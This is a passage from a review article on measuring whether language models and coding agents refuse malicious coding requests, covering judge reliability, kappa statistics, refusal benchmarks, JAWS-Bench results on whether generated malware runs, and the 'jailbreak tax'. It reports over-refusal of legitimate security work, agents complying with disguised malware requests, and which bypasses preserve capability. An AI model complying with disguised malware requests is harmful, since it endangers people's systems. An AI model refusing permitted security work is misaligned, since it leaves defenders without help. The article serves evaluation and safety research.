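These errors greatly affect the benchmark's results. For the same answers, the average refusal rate was 45% according to GPT-4o, 63% according to GPT-4o-mini and 41% according to Llama. If a "positive" is an answer that isn't a refusal, GPT-4o-mini often mistook other answers for refusals and Llama more often did the reverse, which is consistent with their high and low rates. Correcting each average by that judge's net error on the 300 answers gives roughly 41%, 40% and 48%, in the same order. This crude correction suggests that much of the gap comes from the judges' errors.

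### Antivirus services and lists of bad addresses

*RedCode* (2024) scored generated programs with both an LLM judge and VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through more than 70 antivirus engines. The two methods gave very different scores. DeepSeek-Coder, for example, scored 49.4 with the judge but 4.4 with VirusTotal. The paper interprets the low VirusTotal scores as a sign that generated malware is much less malicious than malware written by people.

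*MalGEN* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar result. On average, only 3.8% to 7.1% of the engines flagged its generated samples. The paper argues that this low detection rate doesn't make the samples benign, because the engines missed malicious behaviour that its own analysis found in several stages.

*MalGEN* is right that few antivirus detections don't show a program to be harmless, but they don't show it to be dangerous either. Antivirus products rely partly on resemblance to known malware, and new code may have no such resemblance, whether it is dangerous or useless.

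The result also depends on how many engines have to agree. The median *MalGEN* sample triggered alerts from three to five engines, so it counts as malware if a single alert is enough. When Aonzo and colleagues collected malware to train software classifiers, they required more than 21 alerts, and they allowed up to three in their set of harmless programs.

Verdicts change over time, too. On 28 May 2026, one of 72 engines flagged the malicious file that Microsoft describes. A week later, 7 of 70 flagged the same file. *Maat* (2020) found that at least one engine changed its verdict on almost 85% of a set of Android apps between two scans. A study that scans code on the day a model writes it may therefore get a different result from one that scans it a month later.

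Antivirus errors can spread to human labels. In the game by Aonzo and colleagues, a harmless disk-usage viewer had five antivirus alerts. Among players who looked at the alerts, 23 of 28 experts still judged the program correctly, but only 20 of 61 novices did.

Lists of known bad addresses are narrower. Chen and colleagues used three such detectors to find scam websites in generated code. This works well when the harm lies in the address, because nobody has to guess what the rest of the program is for. However, a list contains only what somebody has already reported, and the file-locking program may not contact any address. Lists of file fingerprints have the same weakness. The fingerprint of Microsoft's file was missing from the published list for its malware family, even though the file's behaviour matched the family's.

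### Behaviour in a sandbox

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by running the program in a sandbox and recording which files it opens, what it changes and where it connects. The disk viewer reads many files, as ransomware does, but the record shows that it never writes to any.

The absence of suspicious behaviour is weaker evidence than its presence. Kaya, Chen and colleagues, in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, studied detectors that learn to recognise malware from records of program behaviour. When set to flag 1% of harmless programs, the detectors caught about 95% of malware in sandbox records. The same kind of detector caught about 17% in records from real users' computers, and about 49% when trained on records from real computers instead.

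Part of the drop is unrelated to the sandbox. The malware on real computers had already evaded an antivirus product's other defences, so it was harder to recognise. Kaya and colleagues estimate that this alone would lower the 95% to about 60%. Much of the rest of the drop occurs because programs behave differently in different environments, and some malware does nothing malicious when it detects a sandbox.

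These figures describe real attacks and don't apply directly to code from a language model, which may do nothing in a sandbox for simpler reasons, such as a missing file or a server that doesn't exist. Testers therefore have to decide in advance what effect would count as success for each request, and give the program something to act on. For the file-locking program, they could fill a folder with test files and try to open them afterwards. Even then, the test would show only the effect, which isn't enough to judge the program malicious, because the IT department's administration tool copies files in a sandbox the same way spyware does.

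### When judges agree

Since each check makes mistakes, studies often compare two judges. Two judges who label nearly everything malicious will usually agree by chance. Cohen's κ, the same statistic as for the human reviewers of insecure code, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' κ measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen prompt collections in their review reports a chance-corrected statistic for its refusal labels. Some rely on labels from their own creators, others on automated judges or address lists. MalwareBench's comparison with experts is more than most of them offer, but it isn't chance-corrected either.

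The correction can matter a lot. On the reading above, GPT-4o and the experts agreed about refusal on 89.67% of the 300 answers, but the paper doesn't say how many answers the experts counted as refusals. κ would be about 0.79, which is good, if they counted 40% of the answers as refusals, but only about 0.23 if they counted 5%.

Matching totals can hide disagreement, as they did for Semgrep and the human reviewers. Suppose two judges each label 76 of 100 items malicious. They may have chosen the same 76, in which case they agree on everything and κ is 1. But the totals are also compatible with this:

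| | Judge B: malicious | Judge B: not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: malicious | 52 | 24 |
| Judge A: not malicious | 24 | 0 |

Here the judges agree on only 52 items, and there is no item that both consider harmless. Two judges who labelled 76% of items malicious at random would agree more often:

- Chance agreement = 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.635
- κ = (0.52 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) ≈ −0.32

Matching totals can occur with anything from perfect agreement to worse than chance, because agreement depends on how many items fall in each of the four cells.

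Two papers show how disagreements between a judge and humans can cancel out in the totals. In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents that write static-analysis rules, an LLM judge gave 334 positive labels out of 600 and human reviewers gave 332. They disagreed on 44 items, split almost evenly between the two directions, and κ was 0.852. In *Beyond the Payload*, a judge and human annotators each found 20 cases out of 192 in which a coding agent had warned its user. Seventeen of those cases were the same, which gives a κ of 0.83. This overlap is better evidence for the judge than the identical totals, which the paper treats as its most important evidence. The totals would also have matched if the judge had picked 20 completely different cases, and κ would then have been about −0.12.

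κ has a weakness of its own when nearly all the labels are the same. If two judges each call 99 of 100 items malicious and differ on which one is harmless, they agree on 98. Chance agreement is 0.9802, so κ is about −0.01. This happened to Young and Moody when their five models sorted MalwareBench's 320 original requests. Pairs of models agreed 98.9% of the time, but Fleiss' κ was −0.006, because almost every label was "code". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, reports values just below zero for types of violation that rarely occurred. A κ near zero in such cases doesn't mean that the judges disagree. It means that the sample has too few items of the rarer kind to show whether the judges can tell the two apart, so a study should report both raw agreement and κ.

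Even a high κ doesn't show that the labels are correct, because judges can share a mistake. Young and Moody addressed part of this problem by replacing all five models in an earlier panel. The two panels agreed on 94.45% of the prompts that both had labeled, so the labels don't depend on the quirks of particular models. But both panels consisted of language models, and they labeled requests, which is easier than judging what a program would do. To find a mistake that all the judges share, a study needs evidence from outside the panel, such as whether the files on a test machine still open after the program runs.

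## Do models refuse malicious requests that are disguised?

Most benchmarks of malicious coding requests report a refusal rate, which is 100% minus the compliance rate, because it is easier to tell whether a model refused than whether its code would do harm. As with any steering prompt, measuring the effect of a disguise requires a baseline, in this case the same requests in plain form. The best-known benchmarks provide only part of this baseline.

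### Naming the harm or describing it

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark designed to measure how often models refuse to write malicious code. Of its 473 prompts, 282 describe the wanted program in words. The other 191 supply malicious code for the model to continue or translate into another programming language. The study tested 11 models, two from OpenAI and nine small open ones. On average, they refused 28.71% of prompts overall, 40.36% of those in words and 11.52% of those that supplied code. Tulu-2-13B refused the fewest (2.96%) and Llama-2-13B the most (48.84%), while ChatGPT-4 refused 35.73%.

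| Type of request | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| In words, naming the harm | 80 | 60.80% |
| In words, only describing the harm | 102 | 28.43% |
| In words, with added text meant to get past safeguards | 100 | 36.18% |
| Existing code to continue | 100 | 15.36% |
| Existing code to translate | 91 | 7.29% |

Models refused less than half as often when a request described the harm without naming it, which suggests that they rely partly on alarming words. However, the researchers compared different requests, sorting the 182 they collected by whether each contained a term from a list of malicious keywords. A program that can be described without such a term may also be milder or closer to a legitimate tool, so the wording may not account for the whole 32-point gap in refusal rates.

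The prompts with added text were built from the requests that only describe the harm, which makes that comparison fairer. The added text raised the average refusal rate from 28.43% to 36.18%, although five models refused less often and six refused more often. ChatGPT-3.5's rate fell from 22.55% to 4.00%, while DeepSeek-Coder-7B's rose from 44.12% to 76.00%. Chen and colleagues attribute ChatGPT-3.5's steep drop to the source of the text, a public collection written largely for ChatGPT. Other models may have refused more often because an obvious attempt to get past safeguards can reveal that the user has something to hide.

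The low rates for existing code are harder to explain. The paper suggests that long inputs distract models from safety, citing a table of refusals by input length. But the table's percentages add up to 100% across the lengths, so they are shares of all refusals rather than refusal rates at each length. Short prompts would account for most refusals simply because they are the most common. The paper also reports that two ranges of longer translation prompts made up 12% and 5% of the data. These ranges produced 22% and 10% of the refusals, so models refused these longer prompts almost twice as often as the average translation prompt.

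Models sometimes refuse more often when a request contains code. According to Young and Moody, *RedCode* found that coding agents rejected risky requests more often when the requests were in code than when they were in ordinary language.

### How large is the drop in MalwareBench?

MalwareBench rewrites each of 320 malicious requirements with 11 methods of disguise, for a total of 3,520 prompts. In the abstract, Li and colleagues report that the average refusal rate fell from 60.93% for the original requirements to 39.92% for the disguised ones, but the paper's tables show a much smaller drop.

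The tables give an average of 61.12% for the original requirements, across 12 models, and 49.65% for the disguised ones, across 29 models. The 12 models tested on both averaged 53.5% on the disguised requirements, a drop of less than eight points.

The two sets of rates may also have been judged differently. The rates for the disguised prompts are averages over three LLM judges. The rates for the original requirements all correspond to whole numbers out of 320, which suggests they come from one judge or from a vote, but the paper doesn't specify which. The table below compares the same 12 models' 61.12% on the original requirements with each judge's average for the disguised prompts.

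| Judge of the disguised prompts | Refused | Change from 61.12% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | −12.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.3% | −13.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.4% | +3.2 points |
| Average of the three | 53.5% | −7.6 points |

GPT-4o agreed most closely with the human experts. If it also labelled the answers to the original requirements, the most reasonable estimate is a drop of about 12 points.

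The differences between models are much larger than that. On the disguised prompts, average refusal rates ranged from 20.51% for Wizard-Coder to 77.29% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Disguising the prompts lowered DeepSeek-R1's rate from 54.38% to 33.54%, but raised o1-preview's from 70.31% to 77.29% and Llama 3.3's from 25.31% to 39.96%. Both increases hold with all three judges. Llama 3.3 still answered most of the disguised requests, so its increase is hardly a sign of strong safeguards.

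Results on CySecBench, a collection of 12,662 prompts, vary similarly between models. Young and Moody report that its disguised prompts succeeded 17.4% of the time with Claude, 65.4% with ChatGPT and 88.4% with Gemini.

Some of the refusals in MalwareBench are probably not refusals. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, classified 81% of the responses to disguised requests from CodeGen-Multi, a very small model, as refusals, while the other judges put the figure at 43% and 40%. Li and colleagues note that small models often produce irrelevant text, which a judge could easily mistake for a refusal. A disguise that confuses a model can therefore raise its measured refusal rate.

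The average also depends on which disguises the researchers chose. Across the 11 methods, average refusal rates ranged from 32% to 73%, and two methods had higher averages than the original requirements. Adding more unsuccessful disguises to the benchmark would raise the average without making any model safer.

A user can try several versions of a request and needs only one to work. The share of requirements that a model refuses in all 11 versions can't exceed its refusal rate for any single method, so on average, models refused at most 32% of the requirements every time. At least 68% got a response other than a refusal in at least one version, although that response may have been useless.

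### Requests to a code interpreter

A code interpreter is a tool that lets a chatbot run the code it writes, usually on the provider's computers. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested whether seven OpenAI and Google models would use one to run tasks that use up a machine's processor time, memory or disk space. The benchmark has 60 direct prompts and 1,200 indirect ones, which combine 60 other tasks with 20 innocent-sounding introductions. The models rarely refused, with rates from 0.5% of all prompts for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini.

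According to the abstract, indirect prompts "substantially weaken model defenses". The refusal rates don't support this for o4-mini, the model that refused most often. It refused about 7.4% of the indirect prompts and at most one of the 60 direct ones. Sixty prompts are a small sample, so o4-mini may not actually be more lenient with direct requests, but there is no sign that the innocent wording of the indirect prompts made it refuse less often.

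The paper's main evidence is that 29.3% of indirect prompts led to timeouts, compared with 6.7% of direct prompts. It presents these as general figures, but they match the results of one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model also completed 25.0% of direct tasks but only 16.0% of indirect ones. Google stops its interpreter after 30 seconds, and the two sets contain different tasks, so the extra timeouts may only mean that the indirect tasks took longer to run.

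It is also debatable whether the models should have refused. Chua kept the tasks within the usual limits of a code interpreter, and the paper's example of a direct prompt is a timed calculation with no stated harmful aim. A developer might send the same request to test a machine's speed. The low refusal rates show that heavy computing seldom leads these models to refuse, which is different from failing to recognise an attack.

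### Explanations and working code

A user can ask how a kind of malware works or ask for the malware itself. Young and Moody report that 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but complied more often with matching requests for code. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

If this is right, the models are most cautious about the less directly usable kind of help, possibly because refusal training relies on examples in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues similarly describe public safety datasets as almost entirely natural language, with little malicious code. However, the 13-model result comes from Young and Moody's own unpublished companion study. Without its prompts and labels, nobody else can check whether the paired requests were equally harmful. The study also covers only coding models, and general-purpose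 models may behave differently.

### Current models and legitimate requests

A model could get a perfect score by refusing every request, so developers now often report how it handles legitimate requests too. These results appear in the system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks.

A LessWrong commentary, *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on general harmful requests and calls the test saturated. The model refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and cybersecurity was one of the main subjects of those mistaken refusals.

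Malicious coding tasks are more difficult. Anthropic tests them in Claude Code, its coding agent, alongside benign and dual-use tasks. A web page titled *Claude Code* reproduces these figures from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026:

| | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.72% | 92.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% | 97.47% |

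Mythos Preview refused more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 but completed fewer legitimate tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only Sonnet 4.6 received an added reminder in its instructions. A model may also fail to complete a task because it lacks the skill, not because it refuses.

Which result is better depends on how common malicious requests are. If 100 of 10,000 requests were malicious and both models behaved as they did in the test, Mythos Preview would let through about 16 fewer malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 but leave about 467 more legitimate tasks unfinished. In practice, the difference in unfinished tasks would probably be much smaller, because the test's legitimate tasks include dual-use ones and most everyday coding looks nothing like an attack. A single successful attack could also do far more damage than a refused task.

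Newer models don't always refuse more malicious requests than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model helped with dual-use and benign security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. These results don't separate plain requests from disguised ones, so they can't show how much a disguise would change refusal rates.

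Anthropic ran the Opus 5.5 test without its additional production safeguards, so customers may encounter refusals that the test didn't count. Anthropic has temporarily given the filters on Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin while it works to reduce false alarms. It made a similar choice for Fable 5.1 and expects that model's filters to keep blocking some benign or borderline uses. Version 5.2 is again one model offered as two products, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a single refusal rate would not describe both Fable and Mythos.

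Mistaken refusals matter most to people who work in security. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow down teams responding to a live attack, while attackers face no such limits. Bianco argues from practice and does not measure how often this happens, but identifies a problem that a test of malicious requests alone would miss.

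Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an independent index that compares how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. One of its five parts tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index covers harmful requests in general, so a good score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model refuses disguised requests for malicious code.

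### Why the rates can't be averaged or ranked

A benchmark's refusal rate depends on its mixture of prompts. If a share wᵢ of the prompts belongs to type i, and a model refuses a share rᵢ of that type, then

overall refusal rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The researchers choose the shares w when they build the collection. The effect is easy to see for Llama-3-8B, which both RMCBench and MalwareBench tested:

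| Requests to Llama-3-8B | Refused |
|---|---|
| RMCBench, naming the harm | 76.25% |
| RMCBench, only describing the harm | 28.43% |
| RMCBench, code to continue | 35.00% |
| RMCBench, code to translate | 13.19% |
| MalwareBench, original requirements | 53.75% |
| MalwareBench, disguised | 53.45% |

This model's rate on a benchmark could fall almost anywhere between 13% and 76%, depending on how much of each type the benchmark includes. The level of detail also matters, since models in MalwareBench refused 66.70% of the original requirements that spelled out specific features but only 47.49% of the more general ones.

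The mix of prompts can even change which of two models ranks higher. In RMCBench, ChatGPT-4 refused 53.90% of the requests in words and 8.90% of those with existing code. Mpt-7B, a much smaller model, refused 44.33% and 33.51%. About 60% of the prompts are in words, so Mpt-7B ranks higher overall, at 39.96% to 35.73%. If more than 72% had been in words, ChatGPT-4 would have ranked higher with the same refusal rates on each type of prompt.

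Refusal rates from MalwareBench and RMCBench can't be compared directly because their requests, models and judges all differ. The disguised prompts in MalwareBench have a higher average refusal rate than RMCBench as a whole (49.65% compared with 28.71%), but this doesn't show that disguises make models more likely to refuse, or that models improved between 2024 and 2025. Averaging these rates with CIRCLE's 0.5% to 7.1%, or with the 2.5% to 54.5% reported for another collection, MOCHA, would not give the refusal rate for any real group of users.

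Using identical prompts makes results only partly comparable, because the judge and the software around the model also affect them. In MalwareBench, which used three judges, the choice of judge shifted an average by more than 20 points. According to Young and Moody, *Breaking the Code* found that attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when the model ran inside a coding agent.

The rules for when a model should refuse also change. Since July 2026, Anthropic has let any customer use Claude Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 did not allow. An old benchmark that counts such requests as malicious would now score the intended behaviour as a failure.

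Refusal rates can change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats a set of biology prompts and finds that the same model can respond differently on different days. Most models' scores were stable between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. These prompts are not about code, but developers can also adjust coding safeguards after release. A comparison of two models is therefore most reliable when the same team tests both in the same period, with the same prompts, settings and judge, and reports whether each refusal came from the model or from a filter.

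## When a model complies, does the harmful code work?

Refusal rates don't show what the user receives when a model complies. *Breaking the Code*, by Saha and colleagues, measures this in the most detail. It introduces JAWS-Bench, a set of malicious tasks for coding agents, and tests seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly inside the open-source agent OpenHands.

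### Three settings and four checks

In the simplest setting, the agent starts in an empty folder and receives one of 182 written requests for a malicious program from RMCBench. Of these requests, 80 name the harm and 102 only describe it. In the single-file setting, the folder contains one of 100 unfinished malicious programs, which the agent must complete. In the multi-file setting, it contains one of 180 malicious projects, with the body of one function removed. A language model without safeguards wrote these projects, and the researchers discarded any that failed a CodeQL check, a VirusTotal analysis or their own review.

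An LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decides whether the agent complied and whether the output is harmful. If the output is harmful, a second agent checks whether the code parses and whether the program runs to the end without errors. The second agent can't edit the files, so it can't repair a broken program.

Saha and colleagues compared the judge's labels with their own on 100 outputs. They found three disagreements, all in the empty-folder setting, and in each case either the judge or the humans had labelled the output unclear. They also checked 50 verdicts on whether a program ran and found no mistakes, but with only 50 checked, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. They don't report how often the human labellers agreed with each other.

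### One hundred requests in an empty folder

The table shows the average results for the seven models, per 100 requests. The percentages use the unrounded figures.

| Stage reached | Out of 100 requests | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent complied | 61 | 61% |
| The output was also judged harmful | 58 | 95% |
| The code also parsed | 52 | 91% |
| The program also ran to the end | 27 | 52% |

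About 45% of the requests that agents accepted led to a harmful program that ran (the rounded figures, 27 out of 61, give 44%). The paper defines every rate as a share of all requests, but its abstract lists the four rates in one sentence, and a reader could mistake the 27% for a share of accepted requests. That would mean only about 16 running programs per 100 requests instead of 27.

The published figures are the unweighted average of two rates, one for requests that name the harm and one for requests that only describe it, even though the second group is larger. Counting every request equally would raise each figure by less than two points.

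The 95% is less informative than it looks, because the judge was told to label an output harmful if it followed the request or even if it only gave a guide to writing the code. Almost any compliant answer meets that standard. The share was also lower in another agent. OpenAI's Codex, running a small GPT-5.1 model, complied with 41% of the same requests, but the judge labelled only 28% of all outputs harmful, or about two-thirds of those where the agent complied.

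Models that comply more often don't necessarily produce more running programs:

| Model | Complied | Harmful and ran | Ran, as a share of complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.5% | 21.9% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0% | 41.5% | 53% |
| Mistral Large | 77.1% | 41.2% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 22.7% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.7% | 33.7% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.0% | 19.4% | 59% |
| o1 | 24.1% | 10.3% | 43% |

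Llama-3-8B complied most often but came fifth for harmful programs that ran. Qwen3-235B accepted far fewer requests and still produced more of them.

The results also make it possible to test whether a rewording that raises compliance lowers the quality of the code. Agents complied with 47.0% of the requests that named the harm and 74.1% of those that only described it. Of the accepted requests, 47.1% and 43.6% led to harmful programs that ran. Multiplying the two rates for each group gives:

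- naming the harm: 0.470 × 0.471 ≈ 0.22
- only describing it: 0.741 × 0.436 ≈ 0.32

The drop in quality was far too small to offset the higher compliance. As in RMCBench, the two groups contain different requests, so the wording may not be the only cause.

### Running without errors and doing damage

A program run in a sandbox may finish without errors only because there was nothing to attack, and the paper doesn't describe setting up any targets.

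A working program can also fail the check. Spyware, for example, is usually meant to keep running in the background, so it may never finish. The share of requests that would lead to a successful attack could therefore be higher or lower than 27%.

Some verdicts may not come from running the code. The agent that runs the programs is instructed to "simulate or describe" the execution steps, and one sample verdict is that the code "would" raise an error. The researchers' review of 50 verdicts suggests that this did little harm to accuracy, at least for deciding whether a program runs.

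Checking for damage after the code runs is more informative. One part of *RedCode* gives agents risky code, or a description of it, and asks them to carry it out in a container. If the task is to delete a file, a script then checks whether the file is still there. The benchmark counts refusals, failed attempts and successful attempts separately. *RedCode* also tested the risky Python code beforehand, so an agent's failure can't be blamed on code that never worked. However, these tasks tell the agent what harmful action to take, so they don't measure how often malware designed by a model succeeds.

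*SeCodePLT* (2024) tests models' network attacks by running them in a simulated network. It reports that leading models at the time could produce complete attacks there. This shows that such attacks are possible, but not how often an ordinary malicious request would lead to one.

*ORCAGen* (2026) applies a similarly strict test for a defensive purpose. The system creates decoys to mislead malware, and to test them the researchers asked models to write keyloggers (programs that record typing), information stealers and ransomware. A sample counted as a success only if it compiled, ran and reproduced the expected malicious behaviour in a controlled environment. Models could produce working samples, but their reliability varied substantially between models and tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't write the samples, so the researchers tested its decoys on malware from GPT-5.5.

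These results are newer than JAWS-Bench's and come closer to measuring harm, but they don't show that the samples would work on someone else's protected computer.

### When most of the attack already exists

Only six of the seven models appear in the results for folders that already contain malicious code. The table compares those six in all three settings, so its figures for the empty folder differ slightly from those above.

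| Share of all tasks | Empty folder | Single file | Multiple files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 56% | 78% | 84% |
| Also judged harmful | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Also parsed | 50% | 26% | 60% |
| Also ran | 28% | 4% | 31% |

The agents complied much more often when they were given existing code. Saha and colleagues think this is because the agents treated the task as ordinary code completion. Compliance was 28 percentage points higher in the multi-file projects than in the empty folder, but the share of harmful programs that ran was only three points higher. That three-point rise is an average across models. GPT-4.1's share rose from 19% to 44%, while Mistral Large's fell from 41% to 23%.

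"Harmful" has a broader meaning in these settings because the judge counts any completion of a malicious program as harmful, even if the added lines are innocent by themselves. The judge also counts an unfilled gap in the code as a refusal, even when the agent tried to help but couldn't edit the file. This may explain why some of the weaker models seem more cautious here.

In the single-file setting, technical failures stopped nearly every program from running. The agent failed at least once to replace the missing section in about half the runs, and it never succeeded in about 11% of runs. Other programs had missing imports or no clear entry point. The multi-file projects supplied more of this structure, which probably helped.

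These results are harder to interpret without a baseline, because the paper doesn't report how often the original, complete programs ran in the same container. If many of them didn't, even perfect completions of those programs would have failed. The checks on the multi-file projects didn't include running them either.

The multi-file results also provide little evidence about whether a model can write malware by itself, since the model had to supply only one function. The empty-folder results are more relevant to a user who starts with only an idea and needs much more help than someone with a nearly finished malicious project.

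### What a coding agent adds

Saha and colleagues also sent the models the 80 requests that name the harm without using an agent. On average, the share of requests with a harmful result was 1.6 times as high with the agent as without it.

That figure is the average of seven separate ratios, so it gives a lot of weight to models that started from a low rate. For o1, the share rose from 10% to 18.75%, a ratio of almost 1.9 but an increase of less than nine percentage points. Averaging the rates first gives 31% without an agent and 45% with one, a 1.4-fold rise. Three of the seven rates without an agent don't correspond to whole numbers out of 80, so some answers may be missing from the comparison.

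GPT-4.1 instead fell from 34% to 15%. Inside the agent, it often asked for clarification, but the test was automated and nobody was there to answer. In the logs of other runs, models that had first refused sometimes complied later, as the agent continued planning and using its tools.

The comparison covers only whether the judge labelled the output harmful, not whether using an agent makes harmful code more likely to run. That seems likely, because an agent can run its code, read the error messages and try again, but testing it would also require running the programs that the models wrote without an agent.

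### Do more capable models write more effective malware?

Another part of *RedCode* has 160 prompts covering eight groups of malware. Each prompt gives the opening of a Python function and describes what the function should do. GPT-4 judges whether the answer includes everything in the description. *RedCode* concludes that more capable models tend to produce "more sophisticated and effective harmful software".

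GPT-4 accepted GPT-4o's code for 69.4% of prompts and Llama-2-7B's for 16.9%. Across the nine models, the correlation between this score and general coding ability, measured by HumanEval, was 0.448. The paper calls this "almost strong", but with so few models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than 20% of the time.

The score depends on both a model's skill and how often it complies, which is part of the problem. Claude Opus scored 1.3% because it refused nearly everything. Among answers that weren't refusals, GPT-4 accepted about 86% of GPT-4o's and 44% of Llama-2-7B's. This gap supports the paper's conclusion better than the correlation does.

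The results with agents don't follow the same pattern. Mistral-7B's score rose from 46.3% to 75.3% when it worked as an agent, above GPT-4o's 72.5%. DeepSeek-Coder's rose by 30 points, to 79.4%. But the agents could see the judge's score and comments while revising their code, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring the code to the judge's criteria. The antivirus results, though weak evidence, don't show a similarly large improvement. DeepSeek-Coder's VirusTotal score didn't change, and no model scored above 5.6%.

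*RedCode* therefore shows that a judge rated some stronger models' malicious code as more complete. It doesn't show that the code was more effective, because this part of the benchmark didn't test what the programs did. JAWS-Bench provides some evidence from actual runs that stronger models more often produce harmful code that runs. In the empty folder, 25% of the requests that Llama-3-8B accepted led to harmful programs that ran, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1 and 66% for Qwen3-235B. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since the figure for o1 was 43%.

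### Does a bypass make the answer worse?

A bypass may get a model to answer but leave it less able to answer well. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax":

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after bypass) / baseline accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% after a bypass, the tax is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80, or 25%.

The quality of a model's answers to harmful requests is hard to measure, because grading them requires expertise and there is often no agreed correct answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore used harmless questions in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then used bypasses to get answers and compared these with the original models' answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects, so that the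 model's own safeguards would block them. They used a version about magical creatures and potions as the baseline, in case unusual wording alone made the problems harder.

The loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. One bypass caused a 91% loss on school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of these, so only about 8% of its answers would have been correct after the bypass. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the loss was at most 26%. How often a bypass got an answer was a weak predictor of how good the answer was, and larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

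Newer results reverse that last finding. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 bypasses on Anthropic's models in May 2026, using five question sets, mainly on biology. They report an average performance loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. The other averages below are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

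| Model | Average loss after a bypass |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 7.7% |

The two studies aren't directly comparable. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of one generation of Llama and counted only the questions that a model answered. Zhu and colleagues compared several Claude models, counted every question, and used the best result from ten ways of asking. The studies also used mostly different bypasses. But on nearly every bypass in the newer study, the stronger models lost no more than the weaker ones, so a few unusual cases don't explain the trend.

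The 7.7% average loss was uneven across the five sets of questions. At maximum effort, Opus 4.6's accuracy on multi-step questions about DNA cloning fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a relative loss of about 25%. The average loss on the other four sets was 3.5%. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall more on tasks requiring more reasoning, but they treat this as suggestive because they had only five sets of questions.

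A percentage loss in accuracy can also make a strong model seem safer than it is. On all five question sets, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still answered more questions correctly after a bypass than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. The average covers all 28 bypasses, but an attacker could choose one that does little damage to the answers. However, most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each bypass degraded the answers, whether or not it would work on a protected model.

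The losses may be larger for agents. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave biology research tasks to an agent using a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. The agent scored 58.6% without a bypass and about 35% on average across nine bypasses, a relative loss of 40%. The same model had lost 8% to 15% on the question sets. But the researchers had adapted bypasses meant for single questions, and the agent often failed to follow them throughout a task. An attacker who designed a bypass for agents might lose less performance.

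*AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of 110 malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime, found that agents kept their capabilities after a bypass and could complete harmful multi-step tasks. According to Nikolić and colleagues, that result covers only one bypass method and relies partly on an LLM judge. The two agent tests don't establish how much capability agents typically lose after a bypass.

None of these tests shows how much a bypass degrades code. The loss in quality could be larger than on biology questions, because one wrong line can stop a program from running, while a multiple-choice answer can be correct despite a mistake in the reasoning. It could also be smaller, because a coding agent can detect that its program has failed and fix it. JAWS-Bench has no baseline for how well the same models would write the same programs without safeguards, so its results can't be used to measure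 the loss.

Researchers could make a first estimate of how each bypass affects a model's code by comparing the model's pass rate on harmless programming tasks with unit tests, with and without the bypass. For malicious code itself, Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safeguards. Researchers could then compare these versions with bypassed models on cybersecurity tasks whose results they can check.

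## What has been found outside the laboratory?

Field evidence can help show whether flaws introduced by AI tools reach software that people use, and whether language models are useful to attackers. It can't show the effect of a particular prompt wording, because researchers don't control the prompts used in ordinary software development or real attacks, and outsiders rarely see them.

### Tracing a published flaw to a tool

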